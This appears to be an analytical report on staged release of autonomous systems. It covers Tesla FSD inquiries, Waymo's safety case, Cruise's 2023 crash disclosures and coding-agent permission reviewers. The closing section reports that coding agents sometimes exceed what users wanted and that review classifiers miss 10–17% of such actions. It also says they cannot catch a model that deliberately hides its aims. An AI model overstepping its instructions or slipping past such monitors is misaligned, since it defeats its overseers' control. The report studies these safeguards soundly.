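General Motors (GM) also relies on a supervising driver, but it restricts where the driver may use the system. GM launched Super Cruise in 2017. The system steers without the driver's hands on the wheel, but only on roads that GM has mapped. At first these were about 130,000 miles of motorway in the United States and Canada. A camera on the steering column checks whether the driver is looking ahead. If the driver keeps looking away, the car gives increasingly strong warnings, then slows to a stop and calls for help.

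By October 2025 GM had extended the network to about 600,000 miles. It said customers had driven 700 million miles hands-free without a reported crash attributed to the system. That record makes Super Cruise look somewhat safer than it is, because motorways are the safest roads per mile and attributing a crash to the system is a matter of judgement. Still, GM has expanded the network more than fourfold while preventing drivers from using the system on roads it was not designed for. A company can therefore release a supervised system with hard limits on where it works, although the product does less as a result.

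Mercedes-Benz let drivers stop supervising, but under much narrower conditions. Drive Pilot, on sale in Germany from 2022, is a Level 3 system, so in slow motorway traffic the driver could watch a film and had about ten seconds to take over when asked. In California and Nevada it worked only on certain freeways, in daylight and clear weather, at up to 40 miles an hour. Mercedes accepted responsibility for how the car drove while the system was on, whereas Tesla leaves that responsibility with the driver on almost every road in the United States.

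In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot, which needs no supervision within its narrow limits, out of the revised S-Class because few people bought it and development was expensive. Tesla sells a supervised system with far fewer limits for $99 a month. Buyers seem to value help on all their journeys more than complete relief from driving on a few. This gives carmakers a strong reason to prefer supervised systems that work in many conditions over unsupervised ones that work in few.

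### The Williston crash and the 2017 recommendations

The death that Tesla disclosed in 2016 occurred on May 7 near Williston, Florida. A lorry turned across the path of a Model S on Autopilot, and neither the car nor its driver, Joshua Brown, braked. Tesla had not designed Autopilot for highways with side roads and crossing traffic, like this one. During the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total.

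The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in September 2017. It blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting Brown stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. The NTSB can't order anyone to act, but it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked for better ways to detect whether a driver is paying attention.

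Tesla rejected the limit on conditions. It argued that an operational design domain does not apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where the system is suitable, according to the NTSB's account after a very similar fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. This follows from the view that a responsible driver is the safeguard. But many drivers are badly equipped to make that decision, since few know which situations a particular version of the software handles poorly. Tesla's engineers know far more about that, and the car can usually detect what kind of road it is on.

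The NTSB had also asked NHTSA to check that carmakers apply such limits. NHTSA did not require them, and Tesla later released FSD for city streets.

### The December 2023 recall

NHTSA returned to the question after a series of Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. In 2022 it widened its investigation to examine whether Autopilot was "undermining the effectiveness of the driver's supervision", the transport journalist Hawkins reported. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The company said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but would carry out the recall to resolve the investigation.

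Tesla sent owners a software update that enlarged the warnings, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. Drivers could still use Autosteer on those roads, so the update strengthened supervision but left the conditions for using the system almost unchanged.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and published its findings from a detailed examination of 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. These crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's weak checks on drivers did not suit such a permissive system. The finding supports Tesla on one point, since attentive drivers could have prevented many of the deaths, but it undermines the assumption that drivers will pay attention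 because a company tells them to.

The same day, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily turn it off again, which made it least useful to the drivers who most needed it.

### The October 2025 inquiry into FSD

Even an attentive driver might not have prevented the crashes that NHTSA began to investigate next. In October 2025 it opened an inquiry into 2,882,566 Teslas with FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports of cars that broke traffic laws, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes. Some had stopped fully at a red light and then started moving while it was still red. A driver who has just watched the car stop correctly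 has little reason to expect it to start again, and only a moment to brake.

Tesla did not immediately comment to Reuters (2025). It had already changed FSD's behaviour at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where several of the incidents happened. This is what supporters mean by fleet learning, though other drivers had to encounter the fault before Tesla corrected it there.

By December 2025 NHTSA had 80 complaints and reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) required Tesla to reconstruct each crash from thirty seconds before the violation and to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. The case for supervised release depends heavily on that assessment. If attentive drivers could have prevented nearly all these crashes, the remedy is to monitor drivers better. If they could not, a driver is no safeguard against this kind of failure, and FSD should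 not make such manoeuvres on public roads until it is more reliable.

Tesla asked for more time because it was answering three large requests at once, which it considered "unduly burdensome", and still had 8,313 records to check by hand. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the affected questions to February 23. According to 力基咨询, the inquiry was still a preliminary evaluation, the lowest stage, in September 2026, and NHTSA had ordered no recall.

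A separate NHTSA inquiry into crashes in poor visibility has advanced further. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall. NHTSA had identified nine crashes in glare, dust and similar conditions, one of which killed a pedestrian in November 2023. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that its cameras' view was poor or did not warn the driver until just before impact. That autumn NHTSA was still waiting for one of Tesla's answers, having extended the deadline to September 23 (NHTSA, 2026).

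According to the same inquiry, Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and the day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which limits what it can learn from them. NHTSA believes that some crashes went unreported as a result. Electrek noted that a third federal inquiry, into how Tesla reports crashes, was open at the same time.

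### The Benavides verdict

A jury has also considered how to divide responsibility between the driver and the company. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

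In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should never have let drivers use Autopilot on such a road. The NTSB had recommended that restriction two years before the crash.

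Tesla replied that McGee alone was at fault because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's braking. It said the verdict was wrong and would set back life-saving technology. Drivers sometimes override the system in this way. In July 2026 the NTSB found that a driver whose Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The jury in McGee's case evidently accepted that he was mostly to blame but still held Tesla partly responsible for how it had designed and sold the system.

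The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported the company in a brief to the federal appeals court. They asked the court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $130 million. They mainly argued that excessive damages discourage innovations that benefit society, which is a legal version of the argument that delay leads to deaths.

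Since the ruling, Tesla has settled several similar cases before trial. One concerned a driver who died when his car, on Autopilot, hit a fire engine in California in 2023, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The settlement terms are confidential, so these cases add nothing to what the public knows about the system. Tesla also won in court in October 2026, when a federal appeals court undid a class action by buyers who said the company had misled them about self-driving, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

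### Unsupervised use, but only inside robotaxi zones

On Tesla's earnings call in October 2026, Elluswamy said unsupervised FSD would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. Owners will be able to add their cars to the fleet that Tesla manages for its robotaxi service, and the cars will drive without supervision only where that service already operates (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). In October, it operated in parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on slower roads.

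After more than 10 billion supervised miles across the country, Tesla plans to start removing drivers in a few small zones, where it will run the operation itself. This suggests that a good supervised record in a place is not enough to show that drivers are no longer needed there. Tesla's plan is close to the stepwise method of the robotaxi companies. Waymo reached driverless service in 14 cities without ever selling a supervised system to the public, so companies can also learn without a large fleet of customers.

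Supervised miles may have made Tesla's software much better, and a defender of early release could add that this improvement is what saves lives. The 2027 plan is consistent with that view, but it gives less support to the idea that supervised miles show when the human supervisor can be removed. The direct evidence on that question comes from unsupervised driving. Tesla had nearly 2 million unsupervised miles in October, under 1% of the 275 million needed to compare its fatal crashes with those of human drivers. If supervised driving in customers' cars has made the software able to handle unfamiliar streets, Tesla should be able to open each new zone with less local testing than the last and without more crashes per mile.

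## The case for widening in steps against a company's own safety case: robotaxis

Some robotaxi companies remove the supervisor early in a small area and then expand in steps. Among them, Waymo has described its method in the most detail. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, and early trials of systems that relied on a person to step in persuaded it to build cars that would never need one to, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020). This approach avoids depending on an inattentive driver, but it gives up the billions of miles of driving that customers could supply.

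### One condition at a time

Before a launch, Waymo defines the operational design domain and sets performance targets for it. In a new city, its staff first drive the cars themselves. Then the software drives with a trained specialist in the car ready to take over, and later it drives without the specialist. Waymo has usually carried its own employees in driverless cars before letting the public ride.

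Driverless service also starts small. In early 2020 Waymo gave between 1,000 and 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, and only 5 to 10% of them had no specialist aboard. Any significant change to the software, vehicle or location calls for a new decision. A car that is ready for residential streets with a limit of 25 miles an hour may need a different analysis for faster roads. The company looks most closely at the decision to remove the specialist.

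Waymo also gets evidence from the specialists' interventions. When a specialist takes over, Waymo simulates what the software would have done next and how the people nearby would have reacted. From many simulations, it predicts how often driverless cars would crash and compares the result with an estimate for human drivers in similar conditions. The prediction's accuracy depends on the model of how other people behave, which Webb and colleagues acknowledge is uncertain. Tesla has published nothing like this for its supervised miles.

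Waymo had to rely on predictions because it had little direct experience of unsupervised driving. By September 2020 its software had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, but only 74,000 of them without a person ready to take over. Even if there had been no serious crashes in those 74,000 miles, Waymo could have been 95% confident only that the rate of serious crashes was below about one per 25,000 miles.

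Small steps limit the harm if a prediction is wrong. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains that when Waymo approves a release, it also caps the fleet's mileage, divides those miles among cities and may exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog. After n miles without a serious crash, a company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n per mile. If it then allows another n/10 miles before the next review, it should expect at most 0.3 serious crashes in that time, compared with up to three if it allows another n miles. This estimate holds only if the new miles resemble the old ones, so it is of little use for predicting crashes in a fleet's first week of snow.

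### How Waymo builds its safety case

In a safety case, a company has to present good test results and also argue how each one supports the claim that the system is safe. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, draws this distinction between the argument and its evidence.

Waymo's main claim is that its service poses no unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) divides that claim among hazards from the hardware, the way the car drives and the running of the service, which includes remote assistance. Each testing method has its own pass mark, called an acceptance criterion. Waymo has to argue that each criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it.

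One such method tests how well the software avoids crashes when somebody else creates the danger. Waymo compares the software with a computer model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard. The software passes if it does at least as well as this model across groups of similar scenarios. Waymo has to defend the model driver as a fair standard, then show that its simulations are realistic, that they cover enough kinds of conflict, and that the software passed. These tests don't cover dangers that the Waymo car creates itself, and they are less informative about the most severe crashes, so Waymo needs other methods for both.

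Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, has criticised safety cases because the people who write them tend to look for evidence that supports a conclusion they already hold. Waymo responded by adding two columns to the table that sets out each argument, one for the argument's limitations and one for alternatives and why Waymo rejected them. Waymo therefore has to write down objections, but it still chooses which ones to include. Favarò and colleagues (2023) also concede that a well-made argument does not imply a good driving system. Their paper explains the method but does not include the safety case itself.

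### Who approves a release

Waymo uses twelve criteria to decide whether a release is ready. They include the predicted crash rate, cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often cars stop where they shouldn't. The specialist responsible for each method reports on the release. A committee of senior managers then drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides.

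The board consists of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, so some of the people who approve a launch are probably also responsible for the service's growth. A separate team of safety experts writes the safety case, and an additional reviewer checks it for bias, but the reviewers work for Waymo too.

Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which gives the process one strong protection against commercial pressure. But it does not publish the targets with the criteria. Favarò and colleagues (2025) argue that the industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Waymo (2025) adds in *Safe to Deploy*, its public summary of the criteria, that crash data collected after a launch confirm its predictions. Outsiders can compare those data with human crash rates, but not with the predictions, which Waymo has kept private.

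The board weighs all twelve criteria together, so missing one does not automatically block a release. That is reasonable, since no one measure captures safety, and Waymo reports that a single event has sometimes stopped a whole deployment. But a board under pressure could decide that good results on other criteria make up for a missed target, and nobody outside the company would know.

International type-approval rules give an outside authority a role here. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that they require a manufacturer to provide a safety argument before an automated vehicle can go on sale. In the United States, Waymo proposed in 2021 that regulation should begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases. Manufacturers would then have to make a safety case, but would judge it themselves.

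### Waymo's route from Phoenix to 15 metropolitan areas

| Step | Who decided | Safety information Waymo published around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: passenger rides near Phoenix, at first with a specialist aboard | Waymo | A description of its technology and safety processes |
| October 2020: driverless rides near Phoenix open to the public | Waymo | Its release method and a summary of its driving record |
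| August 2023: paid driverless rides across San Francisco | Waymo and two state agencies | Its safety-case method and results from a million driverless miles |
| 2024 and 2025: Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula, San José | Waymo and two state agencies | Comparisons with human crash rates |
| November 2025: public rides on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area | Waymo chose the date | The twelve release criteria, without targets |
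| August 2026: permission for Sacramento, San Diego and most of the remaining Bay Area | Waymo and two state agencies | An estimate that its cars have 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers |

The two agencies are California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which judges whether the cars pose an unreasonable risk, and its Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers. Arizona asks a company only for written statements that its cars comply with the law. By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas, most of them in states that require much less than California does, where Waymo's own judgement was usually the decisive one.

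Waymo sometimes moved more slowly than its permits allowed. Its San Francisco permit already covered roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles an hour, at any time of day and in rain or fog, according to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023). But Waymo waited more than two years before offering freeway rides to the public, and carried only employees on freeways in the meantime. No authority imposed that delay. It may have been due as much to software that wasn't ready as to caution.

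The release process did not catch every problem. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides for six weeks in 2026 after videos appeared to show its cars going astray in construction zones. Waymo acknowledged a technical issue but didn't explain exactly what had gone wrong. The pause shows that a company can narrow its own operating envelope, but without an explanation outsiders can't tell whether Waymo tested for construction zones and misjudged the results or missed the problem altogether. A later section covers the recall and a November order on freeway driving.

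The expansion approved on August 14, 2026 went through two state reviews, one after the other. The DMV approved the new areas and a new vehicle, the Ojai, on November 21, 2025. Waymo applied to the CPUC two months later, and that review took six and a half months. The CPUC's earlier reviews took six weeks for Los Angeles (CPUC, 2024) and less than eight for San José, where nobody objected (CPUC, 2025).

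This time San Diego's public transport agency objected. It feared that stopped robotaxis could block its buses and trams, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted cities to have a say in whether they got the service. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff rejected the objections as questions of general policy, which the commission takes up elsewhere. Staff asked Waymo how it handled major disruptions and kept children from riding alone, and approved the plan after the company answered. They left driving safety to the DMV, which had made its decision nine months earlier.

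Waymo chose how quickly to expand within the limits of its permit, and it didn't launch everywhere at once. KALW's *Waymo expanding to Sacramento, San Diego* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to open in San Diego first and was still testing in Sacramento with technicians in the cars.

### Cruise before the crash

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, also expanded in stages under California permits. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) allowed it to charge for driverless rides on certain San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Six months later, Cruise applied to extend the paid service.

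On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Both companies could already give free driverless rides across the city around the clock. The vote therefore mainly let them earn money from those rides, which gave them a reason to put more cars on the road.

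San Francisco's transport agencies had objected to Waymo's application and asked for smaller steps. They wanted the CPUC to exclude downtown streets and rush hours at first, limit how fast the fleet could grow, and create measures of readiness that the public could review for 30 days before each expansion. CPUC staff ruled that these were not valid grounds for a protest. According to CPUC (2023), commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged after the vote that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but believed the cars could make roads safer.

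A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

### The crash of October 2, 2023

That evening a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She suffered serious injuries.

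The car pulled over as its fallback, although it was already in the safest state it could reach, and the manoeuvre added to the harm. An attentive person in the driver's seat would probably have kept the car still and got out to look.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees, including some of those about to brief officials, knew that the car had dragged the woman. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later reconstructed those briefings in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC.

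| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them at first |
|---|---|
| The mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV | Cruise played or tried to play the full 45-second video over a poor connection, and did not mention the dragging |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments | The full video, followed by a discussion of the dragging |
| The CPUC | No video; Cruise employees said it declined their offer to show one |
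| Journalists | A video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman |

NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it only part of the crash, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thought it likely that Cruise had at least tried to play the full video for the DMV, but a forensic examination could not establish which version the DMV saw.

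Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that their car, rather than the Nissan, had started the accident. They planned to show the video without describing it and to answer questions. When the connection failed, "Cruise employees remained silent", Quinn Emanuel wrote in a passage quoted in NPR's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

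### The suspension and GM's exit

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. Days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. Nine senior figures left, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the company cut 24% of its workforce, according to Carscoops.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the law firm Quinn Emanuel found Cruise had not intended to deceive regulators, and instead blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The firm examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers, but it was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Its findings about Cruise's intent therefore rest on one side's memories and records.

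By January 2024, the Justice Department and the US securities regulator were both investigating Cruise, which was offering to pay $75,000 to settle a state case that could have cost it $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024). In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had given NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

A month later, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market, and moved Cruise's engineers to driver assistance. The fines were tiny compared with that loss. Most of the damage came from Cruise losing permission to operate and the trust of regulators and the public.

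### Whether Cruise refutes the stepwise method

Supporters of widening in steps can blame Cruise's suspension on the company's own conduct, since Waymo received the same permission on the same day and is still operating three years later. Gradual expansion also kept Cruise's fleet small enough for one state order to remove every driverless Cruise car from California's roads.

But before the crash, outsiders had little way of telling which of the two companies was safer. Most of the driverless cars that San Francisco recorded blocking traffic were not Waymo's, but the city couldn't tell whether Waymo's cars drove better or simply drove fewer miles, because the companies had submitted their operating data in confidence. If a city that watched both fleets every day couldn't tell which was safer, a safety case that only the company can read gives the public little protection.

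Cruise's engineers could have foreseen that a person might be under a car after a collision, even if they could not have foreseen every sequence of events that might put someone there. Any manoeuvre that moves a car after a crash needs a check for a person underneath. Quinn Emanuel did not review Cruise's safety processes, so its report doesn't establish whether engineers overlooked this hazard or considered it and judged it acceptable.

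Cruise's silence weakens the case for letting companies judge their own safety more than the fault itself does. The stepwise method depends on a company reacting quickly to its own failures. One of Waymo's twelve criteria requires the company to consider immediate action, including suspending the service, when it finds a new source of risk. Cruise knew within a day that its car had dragged someone, but it kept running driverless cars for another three weeks, until the DMV stopped it in California.

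The episode is therefore strong evidence against taking a company's safety case on trust, but much weaker evidence against expanding in small steps, which limited how many people the fault could reach. The evidence against the method as a whole would be stronger if a company reported honestly, followed a careful release process and still repeatedly caused harm it had not predicted. Waymo's trouble in construction zones is a mild example of a missed prediction, but one example isn't enough to judge the method.

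### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla has also expanded its robotaxi service in steps, but it appears to have published no safety case for any of them. On June 22, 2025, it began carrying invited customers in Model Y cars in part of Austin. An employee in the front passenger seat watched the road and could stop the car. Texas did not then require an operating permit for driverless cars, so Tesla decided on its own to launch.

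NHTSA wrote to Tesla nine days later. It asked about remote operation, the size of the fleet and the date of a wider public launch, and it asked for a ride for its staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Auto Safety Regulator Sought Tesla Robotaxi Ride Last Month* (2025). Tesla answered in meetings and asked NHTSA to keep the answers confidential. Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported that NHTSA had no public version to release.

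In January 2026 Tesla began mixing a few cars without a monitor into its fleet, and by August the monitors appeared to be gone. Waymo also removed its specialists gradually, but it had published its general method for deciding when to remove them. Tesla's main public figure was a running total of unsupervised miles. That total is too small to show how rare serious crashes are, and it doesn't show how many crashes Tesla had predicted or would have considered too many.

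Federal crash reports could fill part of this gap if they arrived promptly. By October 2025 NHTSA had opened an inquiry because Tesla had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes, although companies must normally report within days (NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025)). Tesla asked NHTSA to treat parts of its reply as confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025)). The inquiry covers Tesla's crash reporting in general, so it does not show that robotaxi crashes went unreported.

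### The Cybercab and federal self-certification

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. According to Electrek, Tesla first invited a small group of shareholders and friendly influencers, who reportedly had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and then offered rides through its app. Tesla told NHTSA it would gradually add vehicles and cities.

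Removing the controls makes it hard to bring back a human supervisor. If the software in a Model Y begins to fail, Tesla can put an employee back in the car who can take over the driving. An employee in a Cybercab might be able to stop the car but could not steer it.

Tesla certified that the Cybercab met every federal safety standard that applied to it. On the day of the launch, NHTSA opened an inquiry, AQ26002, into the process and technical data behind that certification. The agency is particularly examining how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to a car without manual controls (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Many of the standards assume a driver. For example, a rule about where to mount a mirror could mean that every car needs a mirror, or it could be irrelevant to a car with no driver to use one.

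A company that doubts whether its vehicle complies can ask NHTSA for an exemption first. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had itself certified its vehicle, which has no manual controls, and NHTSA spent years examining that decision. In August 2025 the agency granted Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides and closed the investigation. A company seeking an exemption must wait for NHTSA's decision and accept its conditions, whereas Tesla could start at once and defend its position afterwards.

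The Trump administration is rewriting the standards to suit driverless cars. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that the administration shares Tesla's aim of removing regulatory obstacles but may disagree about how fast to go. Investors reacted to the disagreement. Tesla's shares rose on the day of the launch but lost all of that gain the next day, when NHTSA announced the inquiry, according to Fortune (2026).

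The inquiry can't settle whether the Cybercab drives well, because the standards mostly concern equipment. Tesla could satisfy NHTSA on every standard without presenting any evidence of how its software handles a junction, and a finding that the car doesn't comply wouldn't show that the software is dangerous. A safety case would have to address both whether the car complies and whether it drives well.

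A petition that NHTSA received on September 23 alleges that Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA opened a file, DP26010, on October 9 to decide whether to grant the request for an investigation. The evidence so far is thin. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the agency listed no crashes or injuries (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)).

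A release test should also be able to find this kind of problem. A school-zone limit often applies only at certain hours, so the car has to recognise the place, the sign and whether the limit is in force. Waymo's criteria call for repeated tests of such rules before a release, with a minimum score. If Tesla runs a similar test, it could answer the petition by publishing the results and the score it required before removing the monitors.

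## Coding agents: from approving each command to automatic checking

In about five years, coding agents went from having a person check every step to having software check most steps. Vendors decided on many of these changes themselves, as Tesla and Waymo did for their vehicles. But developers can also loosen an agent's limits with a line in a settings file, and many did so before the vendors changed the defaults.

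### From suggested lines to long runs

In 2021, GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, released a preview of Copilot, which suggested the next few lines of code while a programmer typed. The programmer had to accept a suggestion before it entered the file, and Copilot could not run anything. A bad suggestion might become a bug, but tests or colleagues had a chance to find it before anyone used the program.

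An agent also takes actions, such as opening a file or running a test. The model proposes an action, a program on the developer's computer carries it out, and the model chooses the next action based on the result. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, offered such an agent in late 2024. In the first half of 2025, Copilot gained an agent mode, Anthropic released Claude Code, and OpenAI released a command-line version of Codex. A mistaken command can delete files or alter a live service as soon as it runs, so these products initially required the user's approval for most commands.

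In May 2025 GitHub added a Copilot agent that worked on GitHub's servers and submitted its work as a pull request. The developer reviewed the finished change and did not have to approve the commands that led to it.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) indicates how much work Claude Code does between instructions, based on about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. These shares are rough, because a model estimated them by reading transcripts. Each prompt set off around ten actions, and sometimes more than 100. People who seemed to know their subject well got about 12 actions from each prompt, and novices about five.

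Sessions devoted mainly to operating software, such as deploying it or running data pipelines, also grew from 14% to 21% of the total. A bad change to a live database is often harder to undo than a bad edit to code, which a developer can usually reverse if they keep old versions of the project. More of the agent's work is therefore now in areas where a missed mistake can do serious damage.

### Users loosened the limits first

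In February 2026 Anthropic reported that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Growing trust probably explains some of this rise, but some may also occur because people who dislike the tool rarely reach 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a prompt and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

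That may be right, but longer turns give a user more to interrupt. If a new user's turn has five actions and an experienced user's has 12, the new user interrupts about once per 100 actions and the experienced user about 0.75 times. This is only an illustration, because the action counts come from the later study, which sorted people by knowledge of the subject and not by time with the tool. Users most often interrupted to add context or a correction (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and neither is quite the same as spotting a dangerous command.

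By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in the mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic. About 62% of users had tried that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Many of the permission rules that users wrote themselves barely restricted it, because they allowed any program in a general-purpose language such as Python. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

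OpenAI's own staff, who presumably knew the risks better than most customers, did much the same. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox.

The vendors' best argument for changing the defaults is that a looser check that people leave on may prevent more harm than a strict rule they turn off.

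### A second model as the supervisor

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026 and explains its design in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, since the user can review and undo the edits later. A separate model, the classifier, reviews shell commands, web requests and actions outside the folder before the agent carries them out. It gets the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad command sound reasonable. When it blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way.

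OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for Codex. Codex already worked in a sandbox that limited where it could write and whether it could reach the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex manual, explains that those limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a second agent, instead of the user, decides whether to allow it.

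Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven, so the user had to answer three questions instead of 720.

Cursor has made a similar reviewer the default for new users, as *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Cursor's reviewer can open project files before deciding, because a script's contents can determine whether running it is harmless or destructive.

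| Product | What runs without review | What the second model reviews | How often it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Reading, searching and edits inside the project | Shell commands, web requests and work outside the project | 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on staff use |
| Codex, Auto-review | Work inside the sandbox | Requests to act outside the sandbox | About 1% of requests |
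| Cursor, Auto-review | Commands on an approved list or in a sandbox | Other actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |

The percentages in the last column count different things, so they don't show which product is strictest.

A classifier that rarely blocks actions also lets some dangerous ones through. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The system's quick first filter alone would have missed only 6.6%, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, about 20 times as many as the full system. Anthropic accepted more misses to get fewer needless stops. That suits a company selling longer runs, but it may also be the safer choice if frequent stops lead people to turn the checks off.

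OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of the invented cases in a similar test. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model's request might look harmless.

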